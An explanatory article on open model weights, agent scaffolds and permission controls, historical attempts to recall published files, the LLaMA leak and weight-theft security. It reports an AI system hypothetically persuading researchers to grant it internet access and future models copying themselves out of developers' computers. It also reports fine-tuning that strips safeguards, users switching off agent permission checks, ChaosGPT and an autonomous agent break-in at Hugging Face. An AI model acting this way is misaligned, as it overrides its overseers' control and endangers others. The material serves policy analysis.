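# Open weights, third-party agent software and the limits of a developer's control over what AI systems are allowed to do

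## Weights, scaffolds and who gives an AI system its powers

The developer of an AI model determines its abilities through training. Someone must then decide whether the model can use the internet, run programs, spend money or work unattended overnight. Many proposals for keeping AI safe rely on this second decision, because withholding a tool is far easier than removing a skill from a trained model. But the developer controls that decision only when people use the model through the developer's own products. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published models that anyone can download, and outside programmers have written software that turns other companies' models into agents. In both cases, people outside the company that developed the model choose which tools it gets.

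### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A language model is a long calculation. Software turns a piece of text into numbers and combines them, in a fixed pattern, with billions of stored numbers called weights to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, appends it and runs the calculation again. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The fixed pattern is short compared with the weights, and free general-purpose software already includes it for most published models.

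Anyone who has the weights, the code that runs them and a large enough computer can run the whole model without contacting the developer. A hundred billion weights, stored at half a byte each, take up about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The hardware is the expensive part, since the largest models need several data-centre chips, though people can rent those by the hour. Anyone with the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training at a small fraction of the original cost, can give a model new skills or change how it behaves.

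A developer that wants to prevent this keeps the model closed, which means that the weights stay on its own servers or those of hosting partners, and outside software sends requests over a network interface, or API. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Chinese open-weight models had become "unavoidable" in the global market by December 2025, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Several tiers of access lie between purely internal use and full publication, and they differ in how much the developer can later take back.

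People often call open-weight models "open-source", usually wrongly. Unlike an open-source program, which anyone can read and rebuild, a model cannot be rebuilt from its weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, points out that weights reveal only a fraction of what full accountability would require. It helped the G7 governments write a *Vision on AI openness*, which their digital ministers approved in May 2026. The document sets out four grades of openness. The two called "open source" require the training code, and the higher of them also requires the full training data. "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code to run them, under an unrestricted licence, while "Weights Available AI" permits restrictions, for instance on commercial use.

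Hardly any leading model qualifies for the upper grades. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the software analyst firm RedMonk, sorted 68 models and found that 28 were closed and none was open source. The other 40 were divided equally between the two lower grades, both of which count as open-weight. RedMonk left out fully open models such as AI2's OLMo because it considered them not particularly competitive. The difference between the two lower grades matters little for control. If someone puts a model to a forbidden use, the developer has grounds to complain or sue, but the model file still works.

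### How a model comes to act

A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds it text, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

Suppose that a user asks an agent on her laptop to clear duplicate photographs out of a folder. The work might go like this:

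1. The scaffold sends the model her request, along with a description of one tool, `run_command`, which takes a line of text and executes it as a command on the laptop.
2. The model produces a structured piece of text that names `run_command` and supplies the line `md5sum holiday/*`, which computes a fingerprint of each file in the folder. Nothing has yet happened on the laptop.
3. The scaffold reads this text, executes the command and captures the output. Two files, `beach.jpg` and `beach-copy.jpg`, have the same fingerprint.
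4. The scaffold adds the output to the conversation so far and sends all of it back to the model.
5. The model produces a second request, `rm holiday/beach-copy.jpg`, which would delete the copy.
6. The scaffold executes the command, or first shows it to the user and waits for her consent.
7. The result goes back to the model as text. This time the model produces an ordinary sentence reporting that one duplicate is gone, with no request in it, and the loop ends.

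OpenAI documents the same cycle for its models, in which the code runs "on the application side", meaning in the customer's software.

The photograph disappears at step 6, which doesn't involve the model. If the scaffold had not included `run_command`, the line from step 5 would have been harmless text. The same loop could have moved money if the scaffold had held her bank login. The permissions are therefore part of the scaffold, and whoever runs it grants them.

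In Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming work, users can write rules that allow a tool, deny it or require the user's approval each time. "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model," Anthropic states in the manual. Written instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the program allows. Users also choose a mode. In manual mode, the program stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. A third mode, `bypassPermissions`, skips nearly all the checks. Anthropic introduced the reviewing model in March 2026, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a safer alternative to the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag for long tasks. Some developers were already using that flag, which turns the checks off. Auto mode is now the default for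 interactive sessions, according to the current manual.

A developer keeps some control over how its model is used as long as the model is closed. It can run certain tools, such as web search, on its own servers, filter requests as they arrive, and close accounts. Anthropic can also switch off auto mode remotely. But the developer does not receive the code for the customer's own tools. The model gets only a description of each tool and, later, a result, so a tool described as a database lookup could do something else. Once the weights are on someone else's machine, the developer can no longer filter requests or close accounts, because the model and its tools can run without sending the developer anything.

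DeepSeek-V3, which its Chinese developer released in December 2024, shows how much a model's abilities can differ between its developer's app and third-party software. The company's own chat app could produce text but not search the web. Yet the weights and code were public, so any programmer could build a scaffold with a browser and a command line, according to the AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek-V3* entry. The index, a public database of agents hosted at MIT, lists no guardrails for the system, no monitoring or shutdown procedure and no restrictions on customers. A risk assessment based only on what DeepSeek's own app let the model do would have missed what it could do in other software.

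Training can make a model inclined to refuse requests, and that tendency stays with the weights. If the model never emits the request in step 5, the loop stops, whoever owns the scaffold. This works until somebody retrains the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They judge that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that tamper-resistant training can at best make this laborious. Anyone who holds the model can also easily remove the filters around it.

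### Capability, affordances and granted power

The vocabulary for these distinctions comes largely from Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in November 2023 by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defined a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that its surroundings offer it. Examples include internet access, a code interpreter, a robot arm and a large number of users.

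What a system can do depends on its affordances, so the paper distinguishes three kinds of capability. Write B(A) for the set of things a system could do with affordances A. Its *contextual* capabilities are B(A) for the affordances it has now. Its *reachable* capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its current position. Its *absolute* capabilities include everything in B(A) for any conceivable A. Each set contains the one before. In the paper's examples, a model without an internet connection may have web browsing as an absolute capability but not a contextual one, and a chatbot in cold storage keeps all its absolute capabilities but can't exercise any of them. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, so the addition is a reachable capability.

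"Capability" without an adjective means absolute capability, which is what a model can do when it has suitable means. Granted power is the sum of the affordances that people have chosen to give a system. It excludes any affordances the system might acquire that nobody meant it to have.

On these definitions, publishing a model's weights greatly expands its affordances. Sharkey and colleagues list the extent of a system's distribution as one of the things that determine its affordances, along with its interfaces, scaffolding, guardrails and how it is trained. Publication doesn't change the model's absolute capabilities, but its contextual and reachable capabilities can increase sharply on the day of release.

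The paper treats absolute capability and affordances as independent: a system can be high on one and low on the other, and auditors should apply more scrutiny as either rises. It qualifies this for the most capable systems, whose capability may bring them more affordances. Expensive, highly capable models are targets for theft, and future ones may be able to copy themselves out of the developer's computers. The paper also describes a hypothetical system that can only exchange text with researchers through a terminal. If it is capable enough, it may persuade them to give it an internet connection. Scaffolding makes the two properties harder to separate, because the programs that link models together change their affordances, while the prompts inside those programs change the system's absolute capability. A developer that tests a model in a poor scaffold may therefore underestimate what it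 can do.

The definition of "affordance" varies between papers, so readers need to check which one is in use. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, also from Apollo, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use those affordances. In the photograph example, the command line is an affordance, and the rule about asking before a deletion falls under permissions. Granted power includes both. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for agents, instead classes code execution as a capability and the system's components and design as affordances.

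### The plan to limit power, and the argument against it

If capability and granted power can vary separately, one safety strategy is to let capability rise and limit the power people give AI systems. Stix and colleagues develop this strategy by proposing that organisations ask, for each use, how high the stakes are, whether the task needs a given affordance, and what the smallest sufficient set of permissions is. The last question applies the old computer-security principle of least privilege. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a broader policy on the same separation between capability and power.

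Controlling tools and permissions is practical because an organisation can at least list the tools it has connected, while nobody can yet read a model's full abilities off its weights. Tests of behaviour can show that a dangerous ability is present, but not that it is absent. Stix and colleagues focus on tools and permissions precisely because the role of capabilities and tendencies in a loss of control remains poorly understood. They do not expect restraint to last unaided, however, because they foresee growing economic and strategic pressure to give systems more tools and wider permissions.

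The objection that concerns open weights and third-party agents is different, and would stand even if every developer resisted that pressure. It runs:

1. Weights spread. What only a closed model can do today, a model in many hands will be able to do later, through publication, theft or the progress of rival developers.
2. Nobody can reverse the spread. No patch or recall reaches a copy on a machine that the developer does not control.
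3. Someone will grant everything. Among many holders, at least one will give the model every tool, permission and hour of running time that he has.
4. So capability alone sets the risk. A developer's restraint in granting power makes no difference to the harm a model can do.

The strength of the first premise depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. A lag of many years would give society time to prepare for each new level of capability, but a lag of a few months would leave very little. This lag can be measured, and recent measurements are available for two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model is also relevant to the premise, because its weights spread further than Meta had intended.

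Casper and colleagues illustrate the irreversibility of open release with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the Hugging Face website more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model becomes much harder to get when hosts stop serving it. Earlier attempts to suppress the encryption program PGP, the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS and the printable Liberator pistol provide evidence on whether that added difficulty is useful, as does the withdrawal of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, a closed model, provides a contrast.

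The third premise, the weakest-actor argument, is that once many people hold a model, the least cautious of them determines its granted power. The argument rests mostly on arithmetic. If each of *n* holders has an independent chance *p* of granting everything, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in ten thousand, that chance is about 0.1 per cent with ten holders and above 99 per cent with fifty thousand. The person need not be malicious; some programmers switch off Claude Code's checks for convenience. Auto-GPT, an early agent framework, and ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody built with it and told to destroy humanity, are direct tests of the premise. OpenClaw, a third-party agent, and the 2025 espionage campaign that ran through Claude Code both relied on closed models, so they show how much of the problem arises without weights spreading.

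The fourth line does not quite follow, even if all three premises hold, because "everything" means only everything the least cautious holder has. A hobbyist can give a model access to his laptop and his savings, but not to the controls of a power station. The argument is therefore strongest where the harm requires little beyond the model and a willing user, as in Sharkey and colleagues' example of an open-sourced system able to instruct people in building biological weapons. They conclude, much as the objector does, that developers should be careful about creating highly capable systems in the first place, since protecting society after wide proliferation is "exceptionally, if not impossibly, difficult". Where the harm depends on access that institutions control, those institutions can still refuse to connect the model, whatever its developer has published.

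The first kind of harm is the most urgent for a developer about to publish weights. OpenAI, in its testing of gpt-oss, and DeepSeek, in its release rules, accept the objection and judge a model as though nothing restrained it. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered training data, tries to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start.

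## Published files that could not be withdrawn: PGP, DeCSS and the Liberator pistol

People were arguing over whether a published file can be recalled long before language models existed. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep the encryption program PGP from leaving the country. The film industry then tried to remove DeCSS, a DVD-copying program, from the web, and in 2013 the State Department told a Texas group to withdraw its plans for the Liberator, a printable pistol. None of these efforts eliminated the copies. But that was not always the only aim, and the export controls on encryption achieved more than the failure to contain PGP suggests.

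### PGP, 1991 to 1996

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. US law classed encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a State Department licence under the Arms Export Control Act. On 5 June 1991 Zimmermann sent the program to two friends. They put it on a network for political activists, on bulletin boards around the country and in a Usenet newsgroup, one of the public discussion boards of the early internet. At Zimmermann's request, the newsgroup posting was labelled "US only". He recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he had thought the label controlled where the posting went, but it was only advisory and had little effect.

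Volunteers from several countries offered to improve PGP. Fifteen months later, they and Zimmermann released version 2.0 for several kinds of computer and in about ten languages. US Customs took an interest only after that release. The encryption company RSA Data Security was also trying to suppress PGP. Its head, Jim Bidzos, pressed CompuServe, America Online and several universities to remove it from their machines, but he could not stop it from spreading, according to *Cypher Wars*, an article in *Wired*.

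A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated the case for more than a year. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that made it easy to scan the code back into a working file. The government did not block the book. It had never quite claimed that it could restrict code on paper, which looked too much like speech. Diffie and Landau (2000) suggest in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the book helps to explain why prosecutors dropped the case, though they gave no reason.

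Prosecutors closed their three-year investigation of Zimmermann on 11 January 1996, in a letter that his lawyer, Dubois, reproduced in *News Release* (1996). The prosecutor in charge stressed that the law had not changed and said that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first" (The Irish Times, *Zimmermann case dropped*). The government kept the main export restrictions until January 2000. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), Zimmermann wrote that the investigation had made his program more popular.

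### DeCSS, 1999 to 2001

The film studios moved faster, and they had a law written for the purpose. They encrypted their DVDs with a scheme called CSS, which only licensed players could decrypt. In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by pseudonyms produced DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs. Johansen put it on his website. The studios' trade association noticed in October and sent cease-and-desist letters to sites that carried the program. Some took it down and others refused. In November Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine called *2600*, posted a copy with an article about the affair.

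The studios sued Corley in January 2000 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans distributing tools made to defeat copy protection, whatever the distributor's motive. That month Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to remove the program, and he did. He also urged his readers to post copies, and by July his site linked to nearly five hundred others that claimed to offer it.

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), Corley's lawyers argued that a permanent injunction would be pointless because DeCSS had already spread. Judge Kaplan of the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, admitted that this possibility had troubled him, but he reasoned that a court can forbid someone to burn a pasture even when a wildfire is already heading for it. Every day that a busy website offered DeCSS, somebody who lacked the program might get it there. He barred Corley from posting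 the program or linking to it.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). By then DeCSS had been widely available for well over a year, and programmers had rewritten it in various forms of source code. Kaplan had promised only that his order would close one popular source and warn other people off, not that it would clear the program off the web. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

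### The Liberator, 2013 onwards

In early May 2013, the Texas group Defense Distributed released plans for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. On 8 May, the State Department wrote to the group's founder, Cody Wilson, telling him to take down the plans and nine other files of firearm components. It relied on the Arms Export Control Act, the law under which prosecutors had investigated Zimmermann. But people had already downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, a law-journal article.

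The department had not decided that the files were illegal to publish. It told Wilson to treat them as controlled and remove them "from public access immediately" until it had ruled on their status, Courthouse News reported. Wilson deleted the files from his own site, but told Forbes that removing them from public access "might be an impossible standard", a comment TCT Magazine repeated in *The Liberator De-Liberated*. Other people had already posted copies abroad, beyond the reach of US authorities, the ABA Journal noted.

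The lawsuits over what Defense Distributed could put on its website went on for years. The group sued the State Department in 2015 on free-speech grounds, and in 2016 a federal appeals court declined to suspend the restriction while the case continued. In 2018 the department settled and agreed to let the group publish. A group of states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before the files were due back online. By 2021 responsibility for such files had passed to the Commerce Department, whose rules require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet.

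### What the legal pressure did change

Corley and Wilson both obeyed because the authorities could find them and they had something to lose. But most of the copies belonged to people who were not named in any letter or lawsuit. Legal pressure therefore works best when the parties who need to comply are few and easy to find, and those parties are usually companies.

Diffie and Landau describe how the encryption controls worked mainly through companies. A typical American computer firm made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed exportable products. Encryption is hard to add to a finished product. Making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, and it made it obvious to foreign customers that they were getting the inferior version. Many firms therefore sold products with weak encryption, or none, at home too. Under a 1992 deal with the government,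 they could get quick approval for products whose keys were no longer than 40 bits, which a personal computer could crack in about a month. Diffie and Landau call export control "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption both inside and outside the United States. In 2000, nine years after PGP came out, encryption still protected only a tiny share of the world's communications.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by an expert committee at Congress's request, addressed why a free, strong encryption program made so little difference. Hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download such programs, but companies were unlikely to rely on them because they had little technical support and were separate from the software people used every day. The export controls also deterred companies from including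 features that were allowed. One firm had removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including some that the rules exempted. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption, but it warned against attributing the slow uptake entirely to them, since most Americans didn't use strong encryption at home even though they were free to.

The same committee conceded that some of the foreign targets of most interest to the US government already used practically unbreakable encryption. It also thought that hostile states would be the least likely to hesitate to use pirated software. The controls thus changed the average user's behavior but had little effect on determined users. An intelligence agency that monitors traffic worldwide can count that as a success, but it is close to a failure if one reckless holder is enough to cause the harm, as the weakest-actor argument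 assumes. Similarly, pressure on the companies that build products around open-weight models could greatly reduce ordinary misuse without placing any new limits on a reckless holder of the weights.

The inconvenience of copying films protected the studios for a while. In 2000 a decrypted film took up at least 4.3 gigabytes. An expert needed ten to twenty hours of tedious work to shrink it to fit on a blank CD, and swapping two compressed films over the internet took about six hours. These obstacles probably prevented more copying than the injunction did. Kaplan correctly predicted that faster connections would erode this protection.

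The three histories offer little support for prosecuting harmful use and leaving the file alone. Americans could use PGP legally, so they could not be prosecuted for using it. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of any particular person unlocking a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet. The Court of Appeals explained that Congress had targeted the tools because it feared that copying was already overwhelming ordinary copyright enforcement. A shooting with a Liberator is as easy to prosecute as any other shooting, but only after somebody has fired the gun. Prosecution after the fact would come too late for harms on the scale that worries people about AI.

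Controlling something physical that the file needs looks more promising. Someone with the Liberator's plans still needs a printer to make the pistol and a .380 calibre cartridge to fire it. A government can regulate cartridges however many copies of the plans exist, and US federal law already forbids convicted felons to possess ammunition. It is unclear from the published accounts of the Liberator whether such limits have ever kept anyone from firing a printed pistol. The National Research Council committee saw the same difference between physical objects and information in encryption. Officials could control encryption hardware roughly as they controlled other munitions, but software could cross a border over a telephone line and an algorithm could cross in somebody's head.

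### How far model weights resemble these files

Model weights are much larger than any of the three files. DeCSS took seconds to download in 2000, and PGP fitted in a book, but a 50-gigabyte model is about as big as ten of the films that DeCSS decrypted. Downloading it would have taken about 83 days on the 56-kilobit modems many homes had in 2000. It takes a little over an hour on a 100-megabit line, so file size no longer prevents anyone who really wants a copy from getting one.

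File size affects who will distribute copies. Hundreds of volunteers could host DeCSS for almost nothing, but serving a 50-gigabyte model to thousands of strangers is expensive. This helps to explain why so many people get their models from one website, Hugging Face. An authority that wants a model withdrawn therefore knows whom to ask, although people can still share the model over file-sharing networks, which split the cost among the downloaders. The LLaMA leak and the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are tests of how much such a request can achieve.

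The need for specialised hardware is a better reason to expect a different outcome for open weights. An ordinary computer could run DeCSS and unlock a film in under an hour. The largest models need data-centre chips, roughly as a pistol needs cartridges, and governments already use those chips as a point of control. The comparison fails for any model small enough to run on a good laptop.

Altering a model is easier than altering a program. Skilled volunteers took more than a year to turn the first PGP into version 2.0, far more work than fine-tuning a model requires. Fine-tuning also produces a new file with a different digital fingerprint, so a host that searches only for exact copies will miss it. Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, can pass on some of the old model's abilities without copying its weights.

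Yet a model is harder to re-create than these programs were. Programmers could rewrite DeCSS because the idea behind it was short enough to understand. A retired National Security Agency official told Zimmermann in 2004 that when PGP first appeared, the agency was particularly worried that its source code would show many people how to write strong encryption. Nobody learns to build a language model by reading its weights. Without a copy, or long access to the model's outputs, a rival has to pay for its own training run. If a developer stops a leak before the first copy gets out, the model stays contained until somebody else trains its equal, whereas the government never had a comparable chance to contain PGP.

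The Liberator's plans are as good now as they were in 2013. DeCSS stayed useful because the studios could not easily replace the encryption it broke, since a new scheme might have made millions of existing DVD players obsolete. Many copies of an AI model, by contrast, fall out of use without anyone recalling them, because most users switch when a better model appears. The old model can still do everything it could before, and how much that matters depends on what someone might use it to attack. Defenders with newer models can find and repair many of the software flaws that an old model could exploit. Protecting people against a new pathogen is harder, and a vaccine may take years. The officials who ran the encryption controls knew they could not prevent the spread of strong encryption, so they aimed to delay it. A similar delay for model weights would be most useful where defenders could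 finish their repairs before it ended.

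## The LLaMA leak and the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Meta shared its LLaMA language model only with approved researchers, but the weights leaked after about a week. Runway made the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 publicly available for nearly two years and then took it down, but copies stayed available on the same website. Neither company could take its model out of circulation. Theft from a developer that has shared its weights with nobody is harder to study, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet.

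### LLaMA, February to July 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. There were four versions, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta considered each application separately, but successful applicants received the weights themselves rather than access through an API.

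A week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the whole set over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Somebody also proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Meta did not deny the leak, and Futurism inferred that the source was most likely someone with approved access. LLaMA was now the most powerful language model that the public could download, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

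Users also posted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. In one, Meta called a user's copy an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", as Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported, and that user's page went offline. But BitTorrent users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no single page that Meta could ask to have removed.

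Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was in "the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. The first part soon stopped being true, because hobbyists made the model much easier to use. On 11 March the programmer Simon Willison (2023) ran the smallest version on his MacBook using llama.cpp, a free program by Georgi Gerganov that can store each weight in only four bits, which shrank the model to about 4 gigabytes. Willison later quoted Gerganov as saying that he had "hacked" the program together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. By 13 March people had run the same version, extremely slowly, on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card.

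That day a Stanford group published a way to make LLaMA follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 human-written instructions and answers. They used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 more for less than $500, a small case of distillation. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight data-centre chips, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. This is thin evidence that the two models were equally good, because the students were judging their own model, mostly on everyday requests such as emails and social media posts, but it is better evidence that a small budget could turn LLaMA into a usable assistant.

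The Stanford researchers were among the people Meta had meant LLaMA for, and they kept to its non-commercial licence. They also closed their public demo, partly because their content filters were inadequate. But they had published the training recipe and the data, so anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could repeat the work without the filters. By early April a follow-up project, Alpaca-LoRA, had its own demo on Hugging Face and published instructions for running it on a $55 Raspberry Pi. The $600 spent on Alpaca covered only the last step, after Meta had paid for the expensive ones. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the Stanford researchers, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that he thought much of the model's performance came from LLaMA.

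On 6 June two US senators, Blumenthal and Hawley (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak predictable given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done to track copies, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead. They complained that LLaMA would write a note for a swindler posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The actual uses they cited were milder, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and they conceded that the full scope of possible abuse was not yet known.

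Zuckerberg declined to comment, though Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Meta had given up on secrecy within five months, releasing a successor, Llama 2, in July under a licence that allowed commercial use. The case shows how fast weights can spread in the first days, but not what a developer could achieve by pursuing the copies for years.

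### Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2022 to 2025

As soon as Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in autumn 2022, Stability AI, another company involved with the model, asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, relayed the request in the discussion *Legal issue(s)* and invited both companies to respond in public. Runway's chief executive denied any breach and thanked Stability for donating the computing power. Stability then withdrew its request. One participant argued that Stability had no case anyway, because the licence on earlier versions gave everyone an "irrevocable" right to distribute the model and anything derived from it. No court ruled on that reading, but such a licence would make a later recall harder to justify in law as well as in practice.

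In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*, the Stanford researchers thought the abusive images probably had some influence on the models, although an image generator can combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children even if no training picture contains both. Cleaning the dataset could help only with future models.

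LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing more than 2,000 links. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution. He had identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face that week, days after a Berkeley researcher, David Evan Harris, had asked the company why it was still available. Runway did not mention abuse and described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

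The removal mostly broke links. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help on Hugging Face's forum after getting an error page instead of the model. Another participant replied with the address of a second Hugging Face page that had the same content. In December 2025 Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described the model as still circulating widely, though it gave no number of copies or users. The model's continued availability is well documented, but the amount of abuse committed with it since its withdrawal is not.

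Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a poor test of what a request to Hugging Face could achieve, because Runway deleted its own page and Hugging Face did not delete every copy. The case of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, is more discouraging. Under pressure from payment processors, the site banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, so a ban would need the large hosts to act together.

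### What a release, a leak and a theft leave behind

After a deliberate release, people know which version is official and which company to blame. Researchers could connect Stable Diffusion 1.5 to its training data, and Harris knew whom to ask about it. Users also receive a licence, though they may ignore it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

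The leaked version of LLaMA was also a known one, because Meta had described the model publicly and given approved researchers the same files. But people who downloaded it from 4chan had never accepted Meta's licence, so Meta had to rely on its rights in the files instead. The person most directly responsible for the leak was anonymous, and the senators addressed their questions to Meta.

A thief may leave investigators with none of this. He has no licence, and the developer may not know that he has a copy. He might also have taken an unreleased version that had not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests, which outsiders could not test to prepare for its misuse. But a government that steals a model for its own advantage has little reason to share it, so theft can give a model to a very capable actor without spreading it widely. The weakest-actor argument therefore applies much better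 to leaks and deliberate releases than to theft.

### How hard weights are to steal

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), describes how to protect model weights from theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and identified 38 methods of attack in nine categories. The categories include familiar kinds of hacking, such as exploiting faulty software or stealing passwords, as well as physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers' products, and bribing or blackmailing staff. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Good protection against one category does not make up for a gap in another, because a bribed employee can get past well-secured software.

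The reward for stealing a model's weights is large. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights of such a model could run it for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments).

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

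| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
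| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some believed SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

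The largest models take up terabytes, so a hardware limit on outgoing data can make theft slow. At one megabyte per second, copying a single terabyte would take almost twelve days, during which somebody might notice. The experts argued heatedly over such limits, which some considered very useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They also disagreed about staff access. Some wanted no more than a few dozen people to have permission to reach the weights. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI after RAND's framework had appeared, said that some companies were less strict and that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, but expected this to become rarer.

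A rival could also steal the knowledge needed to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the framework to this kind of knowledge and counted 44 methods of attack. An employee can give away some valuable techniques in a brief conversation, and limits on outgoing data do nothing to prevent that. RAND's researchers thought that most leading developers "might already be implementing" measures close to those at the lower levels, but this does not suggest that any company could keep out a determined state.

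Public evidence of theft is scarce. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The certain case was LLaMA, and the other was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak. No leading developer appears to have announced since then the theft of a closed model's weights from its computers. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because RAND reports that most sophisticated intruders remain undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

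The 2024 estimates may also be too optimistic now that AI agents can carry out attacks. According to DW, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had described as entirely the work of an autonomous agent system. A thief would gain nothing by taking weights that Hugging Face already offers to the public, but similar agents could help steal weights from a company that keeps them private.

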